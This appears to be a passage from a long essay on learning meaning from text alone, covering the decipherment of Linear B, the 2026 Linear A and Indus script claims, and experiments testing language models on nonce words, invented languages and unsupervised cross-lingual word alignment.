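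By September 1951 Ventris had a grid with five columns for vowels and fifteen rows for consonants. He didn't know which vowel or consonant any of them stood for, but if the grid was right, identifying all twenty would give him the sound of every sign on it. Palaima (2017) quotes Ventris's explanation that a guess about one sign's sound also affected every other sign in its row and column, so a careless guess would soon produce nonsense elsewhere.

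Parts of Ventris's grid were wrong. One word's basic form ended in sign 10 and its other forms in 42 or 75, so he gave all three signs the same consonant. Signs 42 and 75 turned out to be *wo* and *we*, but 10 was the plain vowel *u*.

There is unusually good evidence that this stage didn't depend on Greek. Ventris circulated twenty long notes as he worked, mistakes included, so nobody has to rely on his memory of which clue came first. Until the middle of 1952 he expected the language to be related to Etruscan, from ancient Italy. He and Kober brought a lot of general knowledge of languages to the tablets, such as how Latin endings work and what a syllabary looks like.

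### Place names, then Greek

The grid didn't show what sound any sign stood for, and nor did anything else on the tablets, so Ventris got his first few sounds by combining the grid with outside information. Sign 08 was so common at the beginning of words that he took it for *a*. Two other signs resembled the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus, which scholars could already read. *Na* suggested that one row of the grid had the consonant *n*, and *ti* that one column had the vowel *i*. Sign 30, where that row and column met, would then be *ni*.

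Some words headed many lists and often recurred in a fixed order. Accounts from Ugarit, a Syrian city of the same period, listed goods by town, so Ventris guessed that these words were place names. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour near Knossos. A syllabic script would have to spell it roughly as *a-mi-ni-so*, so Ventris looked for a word that began with 08 and had 30 in third place. Only one suitable word, 08-73-30-12, fitted. Sign 73 was in the same column as 30, so it already had the vowel *i* that *mi* required.

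If sign 12 was *so*, all the signs in its column had the vowel *o*. Another common name was 70-52-12. Sign 52 was in the *n* row and the *o* column, so it had to be *no*, and 70 was in the *o* column too. That gave *?o-no-so*, and Ventris needed only one new guess, that the missing consonant was *k*, to read the name as Knossos.

Towns often keep names from an older language, and Greek may have borrowed the word for coriander, *ko-ri-ja-do-no*, so neither these names nor that word yet showed that the tablets were in Greek. But adjectives formed from the place names had endings that matched Greek ones. The words for "boy" and "girl", which an earlier scholar had picked out from lists of women, could now be read as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*. Philologists had already worked out that the oldest Greek forms should be *korwos* and *korwa*. "Total" could be read as *to-so* and *to-sa*, like the Greek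 for "so much".

Ventris called the note "a frivolous digression" and expected the idea to fail. Judson's *The (Ongoing) Decipherment of Linear B* recounts that a month later, on 1 July 1952, Ventris told BBC radio listeners that the tablets were in Greek. Chadwick, a philologist at Cambridge, heard the talk, spent four days trying out Ventris's sound values and found 23 plausible Greek words.

Critics reasonably worried that a determined reader might find Greek anywhere. The spelling rules that Ventris and Chadwick inferred leave out many consonants, so one written word can fit several Greek ones. *Ka-ko*, for example, is *khalkos*, "bronze", but the same rules would allow *kakos*, "bad". Earlier decipherers had produced widely varying readings. One of them read a phrase on a Knossos tablet as "to the great grandmother-eagle", where Chadwick's version has "in the month of Karaerios".

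A tablet that Ventris had not seen convinced most people that his proposed sound values were right. Carl Blegen, who excavated Pylos, tried them on it in 1953. He read *ti-ri-po-de*, "two tripods", beside a picture of three-legged cauldrons and the number 2. He read *qe-to-ro-we*, *ti-ri-o-we* and *a-no-we* beside pots with four, three and no handles, and these words match the Greek for "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless". The text was new, and the pictures showed what the words should mean before Blegen read them, so this was a real test of the sound values.

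Scholars used Greek to confirm the sounds and to find meanings for hundreds of words that the pictures could never have explained. Many details were still obscure. One tablet lists fourteen women, slaves of the priestess, "on account of sacred gold". Scholars can translate it, but they don't know which priestess or what gold, because the scribe was writing for people who already knew.

### Structure, sounds and meanings

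Being able to read a script aloud is different from understanding its language. Franz Steinherr uses "decipherment" only for finding the sounds of unknown signs, so by his definition Etruscan doesn't need deciphering. Anyone who has learned its alphabet, a form of the Greek one, can read an Etruscan inscription aloud. But Etruscan has no known relative close enough to explain its words, so readers understand only part of what they pronounce. Chadwick says one could also imagine understanding texts in an unknown language without knowing how a single sign sounded.

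Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares about 60 signs with Linear B, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026). Scholars can therefore guess how those signs sounded, but not what the words mean. This makes deciphering Linear A more like deciphering Etruscan than like deciphering Linear B in 1950, when the sounds of Linear B's signs were still unknown.

| Script | Structure | Sounds | Word meanings |
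|---|---|---|---|
| Linear B in 1951 | Syllabic; nouns with changing endings | Signs grouped by likely sound, but no sounds known | "Total", a few others, and many words sorted by type |
| Linear B today | Well understood | Known for most signs | Many, through Greek |
| Etruscan | Partly understood | Known | A partial vocabulary |
| Linear A | Probably syllabic | Likely values for the signs it has in common with Linear B | "Total" and very little else |

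Kober found good evidence that the two Cretan scripts, Linear A and Linear B, recorded different languages. She worked almost entirely from the form of the texts, without knowing any of the sounds. The published texts had roughly 700 different sign groups in Linear B and 400 in Linear A, and at most 15 were identical. The words for "total" also differed, and she found no trace in Linear A of Linear B's changing word endings.

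Adkins (2026), in *Cracking the code*, says that every successful decipherment has needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither, which would explain why nobody can repeat Ventris's method on it. But Linear A could have a relative that nobody has recognised. In 1951 Linear B also seemed to have no anchor, because almost everyone had dismissed Greek. Evans had noticed a word beside some foals that he could read as *po-lo*, very like the Greek for "foal", but rejected the reading because he was sure that the language wasn't Greek.

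The shortage of text is harder to overcome. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A*, the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber says one can calculate how much text a provable decipherment needs for each type of script. She says there isn't enough Linear A text if its language is unrelated to any known one.

She adds that a Semitic language would cause similar trouble, because Semitic words often keep their consonants and change their vowels. In Arabic, for instance, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kutiba* means "it was written". A syllabic script would write them as *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only one sign. A reader who didn't know the sounds would have little reason to connect the two words and would need many examples to discover the pattern.

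### Decipherment claims made in 2026

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of biblical Hebrew. He started from a guess about one word in a prayer inscription, according to Stuff, a South African technology site. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Cyrus Gordon had also argued that Linear A was Semitic, in 1957, but persuaded few people. Barber's point about vowels means that such a claim needs more text than most, and little new Linear A text has been found.

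The Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and northwest India, offers even less to work with. Its inscriptions are typically about five signs long, and some scholars doubt that it records a language at all. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes their method. They assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many seals gave names and titles. Claude suggested what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated that word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. Then it judged which language produced the most suitable names, and Old Tamil ranked first. As a check, they scrambled the signs on the seals and ran the test again.

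Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran Japanese through the same code and could "read" a seal in that language too. This is a serious objection because Raj's conclusion depends on the method's ability to tell the right language from a wrong one, as well as on its response to the order of the signs, which scrambling them can test. Short inscriptions make it difficult to tell languages apart. If each sign on a five-sign seal had three plausible readings, the seal would have 3⁵, or 243, possible readings, and one of them might well resemble a name in almost any language. Using the same reading for a sign on every seal rules out some of these, but not many if the sign occurs only a few times.

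Neither claim has won general acceptance, so both scripts remain undeciphered. AI has done better with the Herculaneum scrolls, which the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal, but the problem there was that the letters were hard to see, and most of the scrolls are in Greek. If a model does eventually help someone read Linear A or the Indus script, it will have learned a great deal beforehand. Claude had already been trained on text in Tamil and Sanskrit, and Ventris also knew some Greek before he started.

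### A Scrabble champion and a boy who learned from television

Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who could not speak French, won the French-language world Scrabble championship in 2015 and 2018 against opponents who had spoken it all their lives. He spent about nine weeks learning the list of permitted words before his first win.

Richards shows how far a person can get in one skill with form alone. He could remember an enormous number of French spellings and tell real words from plausible inventions, with little idea of what most of them meant. But Scrabble needs only a small part of French form. Players can ignore which words follow which, although even the learner in the three-sentence library had picked up something about that. Richards also had a complete list of valid words, so he knew that any string missing from it was wrong. A reader of ordinary text can't conclude that a string is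 wrong just because it doesn't appear. The championship didn't test comprehension, since players don't need to know what the words mean.

Sachs, Bard and Johnson (1981) studied two hearing brothers whose deaf parents used little speech with them. The elder, Jim, was three years and nine months old when the researchers first recorded him. He had heard English mainly from television, with a little from other children. He could talk, but less well than other children his age, and he put sentences together in ways that young English speakers normally don't. He improved quickly once he began talking regularly with an adult.

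Television gave Jim much more than text alone would have, because he could see people and objects while he heard the words, but he still didn't learn ordinary English grammar from it. That fits with the finding that American infants learned Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. A person on a screen doesn't look where the child is looking or answer what the child says. But Jim was only one boy, and nobody knows how much he had picked up from playmates or how closely he had listened to the television. His later progress suggests that conversation helped, but it can't show that a child who spent longer with recordings would never learn the grammar.

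No real case matches the library puzzle, in which someone has an enormous amount of text and years to read it. Decipherers have spent years on their work but have had little to read. Scripts such as Linear A survive in thousands of inscriptions at most, and sometimes only hundreds, according to the Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack*. Living languages such as Thai and Hindi have whole libraries, but they also have dictionaries and teachers, so hardly anyone has a reason to spend years reading without them.

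## Language models tested with unknown words

Researchers can test how well language models handle words whose meanings they could not have learned in training. One team trained models on text in which what each symbol stood for changed from passage to passage. Others gave fully trained models English passages with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, or described an invented language in English and asked the models to use it.

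### Symbols with no fixed identity

An ordinary language model has one embedding, a list of numbers, for each token and uses it wherever that token occurs. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained models without fixed embeddings. They gave every token a new random embedding for each passage. That embedding stayed the same throughout the passage, so the model could detect when a token recurred. The model could therefore learn only how tokens repeat and combine, not anything specific to the letter *e* or the word *tree*.

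Huang and colleagues call such a model lexinvariant. Let π be a substitution cipher, which exchanges symbols one for one, and let p be the probability that a model gives to a text. The model is lexinvariant if, for every text and every π,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ))

It has to give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", because the two have the same pattern of repeated letters.

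An example from the paper shows how such a model can still predict text. Suppose a language has only two texts, *babbbb* and *ababab*, and they are equally common. A reader knows this but doesn't know whether someone has swapped the two letters. The page begins "aba". That could be the start of *ababab* unchanged or of *babbbb* with the letters swapped, so the next letter is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. If it is *b*, only *ababab* fits, and the reader can predict the rest with certainty.

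With a real language there are far more ciphers to consider, but the calculation has the same form. If p now stands for the true probabilities of the language, and π⁻¹ undoes the cipher π, the ideal lexinvariant prediction p′ is

p′(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_π p(π⁻¹(xₙ₊₁) | π⁻¹(x₁), …, π⁻¹(xₙ)) × P(π | x₁, …, xₙ)

The first factor is ordinary prediction of the deciphered text, and the second is the probability of each cipher given the text so far. The reader in the example could estimate both because they already knew the two texts.

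### How much text it takes

Huang and colleagues proved that p′ approaches p as the text gets longer. At each step, they add up the differences between the probabilities that the two give to each possible next symbol. If p gives *all* 0.44 and *the* 0.33, while p′ gives them 0.39 and 0.38 and agrees with p about everything else, the total difference is 0.10. For a text of T symbols from a vocabulary of d, the average difference is at most ε, with a probability greater than 1 − δ, once

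T ≥ (d / ε⁴) × polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ)

The last factor grows only as a power of logarithms and includes an unspecified constant. Without that factor, a vocabulary of 128 characters and an ε of 0.1 would require 1.28 million characters of text, or roughly two novels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would require 320 million tokens, which would take a person nearly five years to read at 250 tokens a minute for twelve hours a day. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by 16.

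A limit of this kind must exist because p′ starts by giving equal probability to each of the d! possible ciphers. One of them is right, so p′ gives any text at least 1/d! of the probability that p gives it. Its total penalty can therefore exceed p's by at most ln d!, however long the text is. For an alphabet of 128 characters, ln d! is about 496. The excess could therefore average almost 1 per character over a text of 500 characters, but at most 0.005 over one of 100,000.

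The theorem holds for any language, even one whose cipher nobody could fully work out. If two symbols are used in exactly the same ways, a reader who confuses them will predict as well as one who doesn't. A reader can therefore predict well without knowing what the text is about. In the three-sentence library, for example, the counts were the same for animals and condiments.

The theorem also assumes a reader who already knows p, whereas the models tested had to learn it. Each was a small transformer with 150 million weights, trained on about 16 million passages of up to 512 tokens, with new random embeddings for each passage. In the version that read single characters, perplexity after 511 characters was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model of the same size. Huang and colleagues call this almost comparable, which is a little generous, since the difference is like choosing among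 three or four options instead of two. But the gap had shrunk from an initial nine times the ordinary model's average perplexity to about 0.7 times.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly. A passage of 512 tokens contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, and many of its tokens occur just once. The model could still make some use of spaces, punctuation and articles, which repeat often enough to show a pattern. Its position is close to that of Bender's visitor with a list of probable function words. Models trained on computer code closed the gap faster than models trained on Wikipedia, because code is more regular.

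### Solving ciphers

To test whether the character model had worked out the cipher, Huang and colleagues gave it English text with the lowercase letters swapped for one another. They trained a second, much smaller network to predict the real letter from the first model's internal activity. For each enciphered letter, they took the second network's most common prediction in the last 100 characters of a passage. Over 1,000 passages, these predictions were right 99.6% of the time on average.

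In one passage they replaced only the letter *b* with *z*. A man called Joe is walking with a "zat", which could be a bat, a hat, a cat or a mat. The wind carries the zat off, and it flies "zackward". The small network at first gave all letters about equal probability, then narrowed its answers to *b*, *c*, *h* and *m*, and had settled on *b* by the end.

The 99.6% result depended on labels, because the small network was trained with the right answers. The lexinvariant model can't name a letter, since it treats a text and its enciphered copy as the same. Its internal activity for an enciphered *b* must resemble its activity for *b* in other passages, and the small network learned from the labels which letter that activity corresponded to. Merrill and colleagues similarly needed labels to learn which way entailment affected a model's probabilities.

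The model had also learned from its training how long English words are, which letters double, and how often the most common word appears, all of which could help it with English text under a cipher. Its position was like that of someone solving a newspaper cryptogram who knows that the answer is in English. A newcomer to the Thai library has no comparable knowledge of Thai.

How the model learned this is more relevant to the puzzle. It started from random weights, knowing no language, and learned the structure of the text from millions of passages whose symbols all changed from one passage to the next. It also became better than an ordinary model at learning a symbol's role from a short context. In one task, a model sees a list of paired arbitrary symbols and has to give the partner of one of them. The character model trained on a mixed collection of text was right 92% of the time, compared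 with 49% for its ordinary counterpart.

Most of this evidence concerns letters, which have no meanings. The closest thing to a test of word meaning is a single passage that Huang and colleagues wrote for the 32,000-token model, repeating simple words many times. Every word was given a random embedding, and at the end the model had to choose which of *restaurants*, *music*, *coffee* and *father* was a drink. It chose *coffee*, which had occurred only once before the question. Huang and colleagues take their results to mean that a model can infer the meaning of symbols even when they are not "grounded stably". Here the meaning would be a small part of a word's conceptual role, since the model had linked one unknown symbol with another that stood for drinks. We can't tell from one specially written passage how often that would work.

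### English with its content words replaced

In 1903 Andrew Ingraham published the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". An English speaker can tell that there are several doshes and that the gostak does something to them, but not much else. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave current language models whole passages of such sentences and found that the models could do much more with them.

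The method is named after Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky*. A program finds the content words in a passage, removes their endings, substitutes nonce words and puts the endings back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Every occurrence of an English word gets the same nonce word throughout the passage. Function words, numerals, punctuation, capitalization and word order stay the same.

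One passage explaining a point of American law included the clause "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint, the strith phlaint is whoaped". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated this as "If a state law conflicts with federal law, the state law is invalidated", which matched the original exactly. Later in the passage, it wrote about cigarette warnings, while the original was about hearing aid labels.

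Another passage came from a sports report that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested on the day it appeared, so it couldn't have been in the training text. The model turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", and correctly made the rest a story about an American football player's contract. It named the teams as the Giants and the Eagles instead of the Steelers and the Dolphins. The numbers and sentence patterns were enough to identify the sport but not the teams.

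A third passage was a Reddit question from someone who had eaten *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, and wanted to know whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about whether MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored one word, *Netherlands*, the model wrote about *rookvlees*, a Dutch smoked beef. Both versions included a worried shopper and a confusing label. Restoring that word improved the translation so much because the model had already learned which foods Dutch people eat on bread.

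Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, relate these results to construction grammar, the theory that sentence patterns have meanings of their own. "He sneezed the napkin off the table" makes sense, although *sneeze* doesn't normally take an object, because the pattern means that someone causes something to move somewhere. A single pattern leaves many possibilities open, so "He lorped it on the molp" might be about putting, hanging or stacking. But if the previous words were "There was nowhere else to leave the car", *lorped* probably means "parked". Lupyan and Yang propose that sentences narrow down one another's meanings in this way even when they are made largely of nonsense. They say they have only a vague idea of how a model does this, and don't know whether it identifies the topic first or builds up to it from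 smaller patterns.

### Results on 150 passages

For the main test, Lupyan and Yang took 150 passages averaging 557 tokens, 50 each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the prompt that nonsense words had replaced English ones, and asked it to translate the passage into ordinary English and make specific guesses. They then used another OpenAI model to compute one embedding for the whole original and one for the whole translation. The score was the similarity between these embeddings, with 1 for identical texts.

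The average score was 0.59, with a range from 0.34 to 0.99. The average similarity between a translation and a different passage of the same genre was 0.43, so the translations were clearly related to their own originals, and the model hadn't produced a typical screenplay every time.

The quality of a translation is hard to judge from a score of 0.59. Lupyan and Yang trust their measure below 0.3 and above 0.7. They found that between those values, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can get the same score as one with the wrong gist and some right details, though the second kind is rarer. In one case, more context raised the score from 0.37 to 0.64 for a sentence about an old mare grazing on a hillside, but neither translation mentioned a horse.

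The model was best at translating words such as *thank*, *think*, *know*, *want* and *tell*. Nouns were among the hardest. This makes sense if sentence patterns provide most of the clues, because verbs like these appear in distinctive patterns, such as *think that* and *tell someone to*, while *mare* and *cow* can appear in nearly all the same sentences. Common English words were also easier to recover than rare ones, and a word's frequency in English mattered more than how often it occurred in the passage. A learner relying mainly on the passage would presumably benefit most from seeing the word again, but a model that already knows English can do well by guessing common words.

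### Memory of the original texts

The model recovered only one passage almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The passage came from *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in the model's training data. The model turned "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz" into "My father's family name being Pirrip". The nonsense contains no clue to the name Pirrip, so the model must have recognised the novel from its function words, endings and punctuation.

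To measure how much this kind of memory helped, Lupyan and Yang matched nine passages from sources such as Wikipedia with nine from unpublished student essays on the same topics. The passages from the training data averaged 0.69 and the unpublished ones 0.61. The difference wasn't statistically reliable, but nine pairs were too few to detect anything but a large difference. Several unpublished passages scored higher than familiar ones, so the model doesn't need to have seen the exact text to score well.

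A model that has never seen a text may still have been trained on others about the same subject. The best translation of an essay, with a score of 0.92, was of a passage about a film. The nonsense version replaced the name of a character, Chow Mo-wan, with "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", but the model called him Chow. It could not have got that name from the nonsense text. It must have recognised the plot, because many people have written about the film, even though it had never seen this essay. A new text about a familiar subject is therefore only a partial test of what the text's structure contributes. A Wikipedia passage on the same topic scored only 0.54, so the model doesn't always recognise a subject that was in its training data.

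### Removing more of the English

Lupyan and Yang also made five harder versions of the 150 passages. In one, auxiliary verbs such as *can* and *must* became nonsense too, and in another, prepositions did as well. A third version had no capital letters or numerals, and a fourth had no punctuation except full stops. Each of these four changes lowered the average score.

The fifth version replaced every content word with the word BLANK. The opening of the legal passage became "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". The average score was no lower than with nonce words, but scores varied more from passage to passage. Some texts became impossible to recover, and others were recovered much better.

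This is the most informative result in the study. When a nonce word such as *phlaint* recurs, a reader can compare the places where it occurs, which is how anyone would have to learn a word in the library. Blanks remove this information, because a reader can't tell whether two missing words are the same. If removing it does no harm on average, the model must have succeeded mostly by filling gaps in English, not by learning the nonce words from their distributional patterns. The lexinvariant models had the opposite problem, since they saw the repetitions but had no familiar words around them.

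Gemini 3 Pro also contributed information of its own when it restored the legal passage from blanks. It correctly named the state as Massachusetts, though nothing in the blanks distinguished Massachusetts from Ohio. The model might have seen the passage, which came from a published paper, although no model ever recovered the hearing aids. It might instead have known of a similar case.

### Which models could do it

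In a footnote, Lupyan and Yang report that base models can't do the task, and that models trained to follow instructions but not to reason do it badly. Only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1.

So next-word prediction alone didn't produce this ability in a usable form, at least in the models tested. But a base model may not follow instructions, so its failure doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. Writing out steps also lets a model guess a topic, check the guess against later sentences and revise it. Ventris worked in much the same way in his twenty notes on Linear B.

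People can do a little of this too. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, English-speaking adults went once through a children's story of about 600 words, many of which had been replaced with nonsense words. Like the models, they knew all the English that remained. Afterwards, 38% of them chose "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which had replaced *cricket*, while none of the people who hadn't been given the story did.

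### Playing a game in Gostakian

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also tried a model on *The Gostak*, a 2001 text adventure game written in nonsense words with English grammar. The game begins "This is the delcot of tondam, where gitches frike and duscats glake". Players type commands, and the game replies in the same language. When it can't interpret a command, it replies "That's not a dape I recognise", and most people would guess from this that a dape is a command.

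The model couldn't translate the game's words before playing. After about ten minutes of play, it defined *dape* as a valid command, *tunk* as something like "strike" and *gostak* as the character the player controls. Its other definitions were vaguer, and several amounted to "interact with something". Earlier players have put Gostakian dictionaries online, but the model's failure to translate the words before playing suggests that its definitions didn't come from one.

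Unlike a library, the game responds to what the model types. It rejected "inspect glauds" and then "look glauds", but when the model typed "vorl glauds", the game prompted it to specify which of five glauds it meant. Such replies are a limited form of grounding, even though they consist only of text. The model also had prior knowledge of how such games work, with places to visit, objects to examine and enemies to fight.

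### Invented languages explained in English

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, used invented languages to test the common claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021. In the strong version of the claim, as Zimmerman and colleagues state it, models depend on fairly superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They therefore designed tasks in which a system that relied on such patterns would give the right answer a very low probability.

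Each prompt described the rules of a language in English but gave no example of a correct answer. The five systems tested were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base model from the Llama 3 family, Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen3 without it. They made 50 attempts at each task. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

In one set of tasks, the models wrote stories from two prompts. Both prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. One was for a story in a language whose words were built from those pairs, and the other was for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the new language and 0.2% in its typical English story. The Llama base model showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of story. The other models did, so they weren't merely echoing the pairs in the prompt. The test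 doesn't show that the stories in the new language meant anything, because a meaningless string of the listed pairs would also have scored well.

In a second set, the models had to write English stories with an extra, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending *-qw*, beside every verb. At first they mostly added verbs that were close in meaning to the real ones, with a typical similarity of 0.90. When they were told that the extra verb should feel random, the similarity dropped in all five systems, to a typical value of 0.20. The models didn't always mark the right verb. For example, GPT-4o wrote "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", where the ending belonged on *sleep*.

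The most demanding task was a translation into digits and punctuation marks. The sentences were "Her mother's cat was happy" and "His cat's father was sad". In the invented language, 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes a word female and 4 makes a pronoun possessive, so *her* is 354. A male parent is 7, a mother is therefore 75, and a 6 for possession gives 756. A cat is 8. The verb *to be* is 9, and the past tense uses 5 again, so *was* is 95. An exclamation mark on the verb shows a happy feeling, a zero separates words and a dash ends the sentence. The first sentence is therefore 354075608095!-

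With reasoning, Qwen occasionally got both sentences exactly right, and many of its near misses left out the 4 in *her*. Its median score was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match of character sequences. The medians were 0.06 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for Qwen without reasoning, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama. In an easier translation task between two invented languages, all five systems did better than random strings. But the question and the answer both contained *Mary* and the verb stems, so a model could beat a random string by copying the question, as Llama sometimes did.

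Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for phrases from their prompts and answers, and found no sign of the tasks. Frequent exposure to the pair can't explain why Qwen put 354 next to 0756. It must have represented the rules in some form and combined them, so the strong claim is false for at least Qwen. The base model they tested, which would have provided the best evidence about next-word prediction alone, gave the weakest results.

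The study distinguishes meaning from superficial pattern better than it distinguishes meaning from statistical learning in general. Zimmerman and colleagues don't aim for the second distinction, because they think learning from statistics can produce abstract representations. They also don't claim that the models understand as people do. The main limitation for the library puzzle is that the rules were in English. A visitor to the Thai library who found a complete Thai grammar in English would no longer be learning from Thai text alone.

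### How much the structure explains

Lupyan and Yang conclude that grammatical structure limits what words can mean much more than people had imagined. A sceptic could reply that the models only reused meanings they had already learned from ordinary English. Both can be true, because the models can use structure to rule out some readings and prior knowledge to choose among the rest.

The opening of the legal passage has 13 words, and the version with blanks keeps five of them: *in*, *the*, *has*, *over* and *any*. Even if only 1,000 English words could fill each of the eight gaps, there would be 10²⁴ possible sentences. The rest of the passage rules out many of these, but a reader who knew nothing about American law would have no reason to prefer the right one. In the example with the Steelers and the Dolphins, prior knowledge couldn't identify the right teams either, and the model filled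 the gaps with teams that were equally likely but wrong.

The results do support part of what Lupyan and Yang say about structure. Passages with a higher proportion of function words were easier to recover, and longer context helped even when it was full of nonsense. Most people would probably not have predicted that a passage about conflicting laws could be identified with blanks in place of its missing words. But the five words left in that sentence are familiar, and a reader has to know what *over* means to see that one thing has priority over another. The visitor to the Thai library could pick out these words by their frequency but could not understand them.

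The lexinvariant models are better evidence of what a learner can learn from text alone, since they had no familiar words and began with random weights. But they mainly learned to predict characters.

### A test without a known language

Every base model starts training with random weights, so even English is an unknown language to it. If a developer consistently swapped each token in the training text for another, training would go the same way, because the initial embeddings are random. It is difficult to test what the model has learned without adding knowledge from elsewhere. The training text would have to be in one language, with no translations or language lessons. The questions would have to be in the same language, and the text shouldn't contain their answers. People who know the language could grade the model's answers, but they couldn't train it on graded examples first. Even then,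 the test would measure conceptual role, and testing reference would also require objects or pictures.

A model that already knows English needs a different test, closer to the situation of an adult in the library. The experimenters would have to disguise the function words, endings, numerals and punctuation as well as the content words, use a word order unlike that of English, and not tell the model what kind of text it was. The subject would have to be something nobody has written about in a language the model knows, such as the history of an invented country, so that the model couldn't recognise the story as it recognised Chow's. The text would also have to be long, since even the lexinvariant models, which had trained for this kind of task, made slow progress with 32,000 unknown tokens in a short passage.

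The experimenters should also give the model a version of the text with the words in random order. If the model translated that version just as fluently, its translation of the real text would be no more convincing than the Japanese reading of the Indus seal.

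## Matching an unknown language to a known one without a dictionary

An adult in the Thai library has the books on the shelves and all the English they remember, but no page connects the two. Researchers can put a program in much the same position by giving it a large amount of text in each of two languages, with no translations. The program can then compare the patterns in the two languages and look for a way to match them.

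### Three words and their distances

Suppose a reader has worked out from English books how far apart three words are in usage. *Dog* and *cat* are 1 unit apart, *dog* and *stone* are 4 apart, and *cat* and *stone* are 4.5 apart. The reader has also measured three words of an unknown language, *a*, *b* and *c*. Words *b* and *c* are 1 unit apart, *a* and *b* are 4 apart, and *a* and *c* are 4.5 apart.

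Each language has only one close pair, so *b* and *c* must be *dog* and *cat* in some order, and *a* must be *stone*. *Dog* is 4 from *stone*, and *b* is 4 from *a*, so *b* is *dog* and *c* is *cat*. The reader has translated three words without a dictionary or a picture by assuming that the words stand for the same three things and that both languages use them in the same way.

If the distance between *cat* and *stone* were 4 instead, and the distance between *a* and *c* were also 4, *a* would still be *stone*, but *b* could be either *dog* or *cat*, because both readings would fit perfectly. More text that only confirmed these distances wouldn't help, but a fourth word in each language might. If *kennel* is 2 from *dog* and 3 from *cat*, and the fourth unknown word is 2 from *b* and 3 from *c*, then *b* is *dog* again.

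In general, if X holds the known distances and Y the unknown ones, the program looks for the matching π that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

In the original example, the correct matching gives a total of 0. Swapping *dog* and *cat* gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so fairly small measurement errors could make the wrong matching look better. There are only six ways to match three words, but the number of ways to match 20,000 words has more than 77,000 digits, too many for any computer to try.

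*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) describes a shortcut. For each word, a program makes a sorted list of its similarities to all the other words, then looks for a word in the other language with a similar list. In the example, *dog* has the distances 1 and 4, *cat* has 1 and 4.5, and *stone* has 4 and 4.5, which is enough to identify all three. In the symmetrical version, *dog* and *cat* both have 1 and 4, so their lists can't be used to tell them apart.

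With real words, the sorted lists are only a rough guide. For English and Italian, they produced a dictionary in which 0.52% of the translations were correct. The program then repeatedly found the best overall fit that the current dictionary allowed and used that fit to make a new dictionary. At each step, it left out some candidate pairs at random to avoid settling too early on a poor answer. By the end, about 48% of its translations were correct.

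*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) points out that most programs of this type never check whether another matching would fit just as well. The paper assumes that the two sets of representations share the same underlying geometry, and concludes that the match is then unique as long as something breaks any symmetry.

### Translating words

Conneau, Lample and colleagues drew attention to the method with *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). They trained word embeddings for each language separately on that language's Wikipedia. Each embedding was a list of 300 numbers, so a language formed a cloud of points in 300 dimensions. The program then looked for a single rotation that would line up one language's cloud with another's, such as English with Spanish. A rotation leaves the distances between words within a language unchanged.

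To find the rotation, the program trained a second network to tell rotated English points from Spanish points, while adjusting the rotation to make them harder to tell apart. Once the two sets of points roughly coincided, the program paired frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, used these pairs as a provisional dictionary, and calculated the rotation that fitted them best. To translate a word, it chose the nearest point in the other language, with a correction for points that lie close to nearly everything.

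Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 words in each language, with 200,000 candidate translations to choose from. For comparison, they calculated the rotation from a dictionary of 5,000 words.

| From English to | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
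| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

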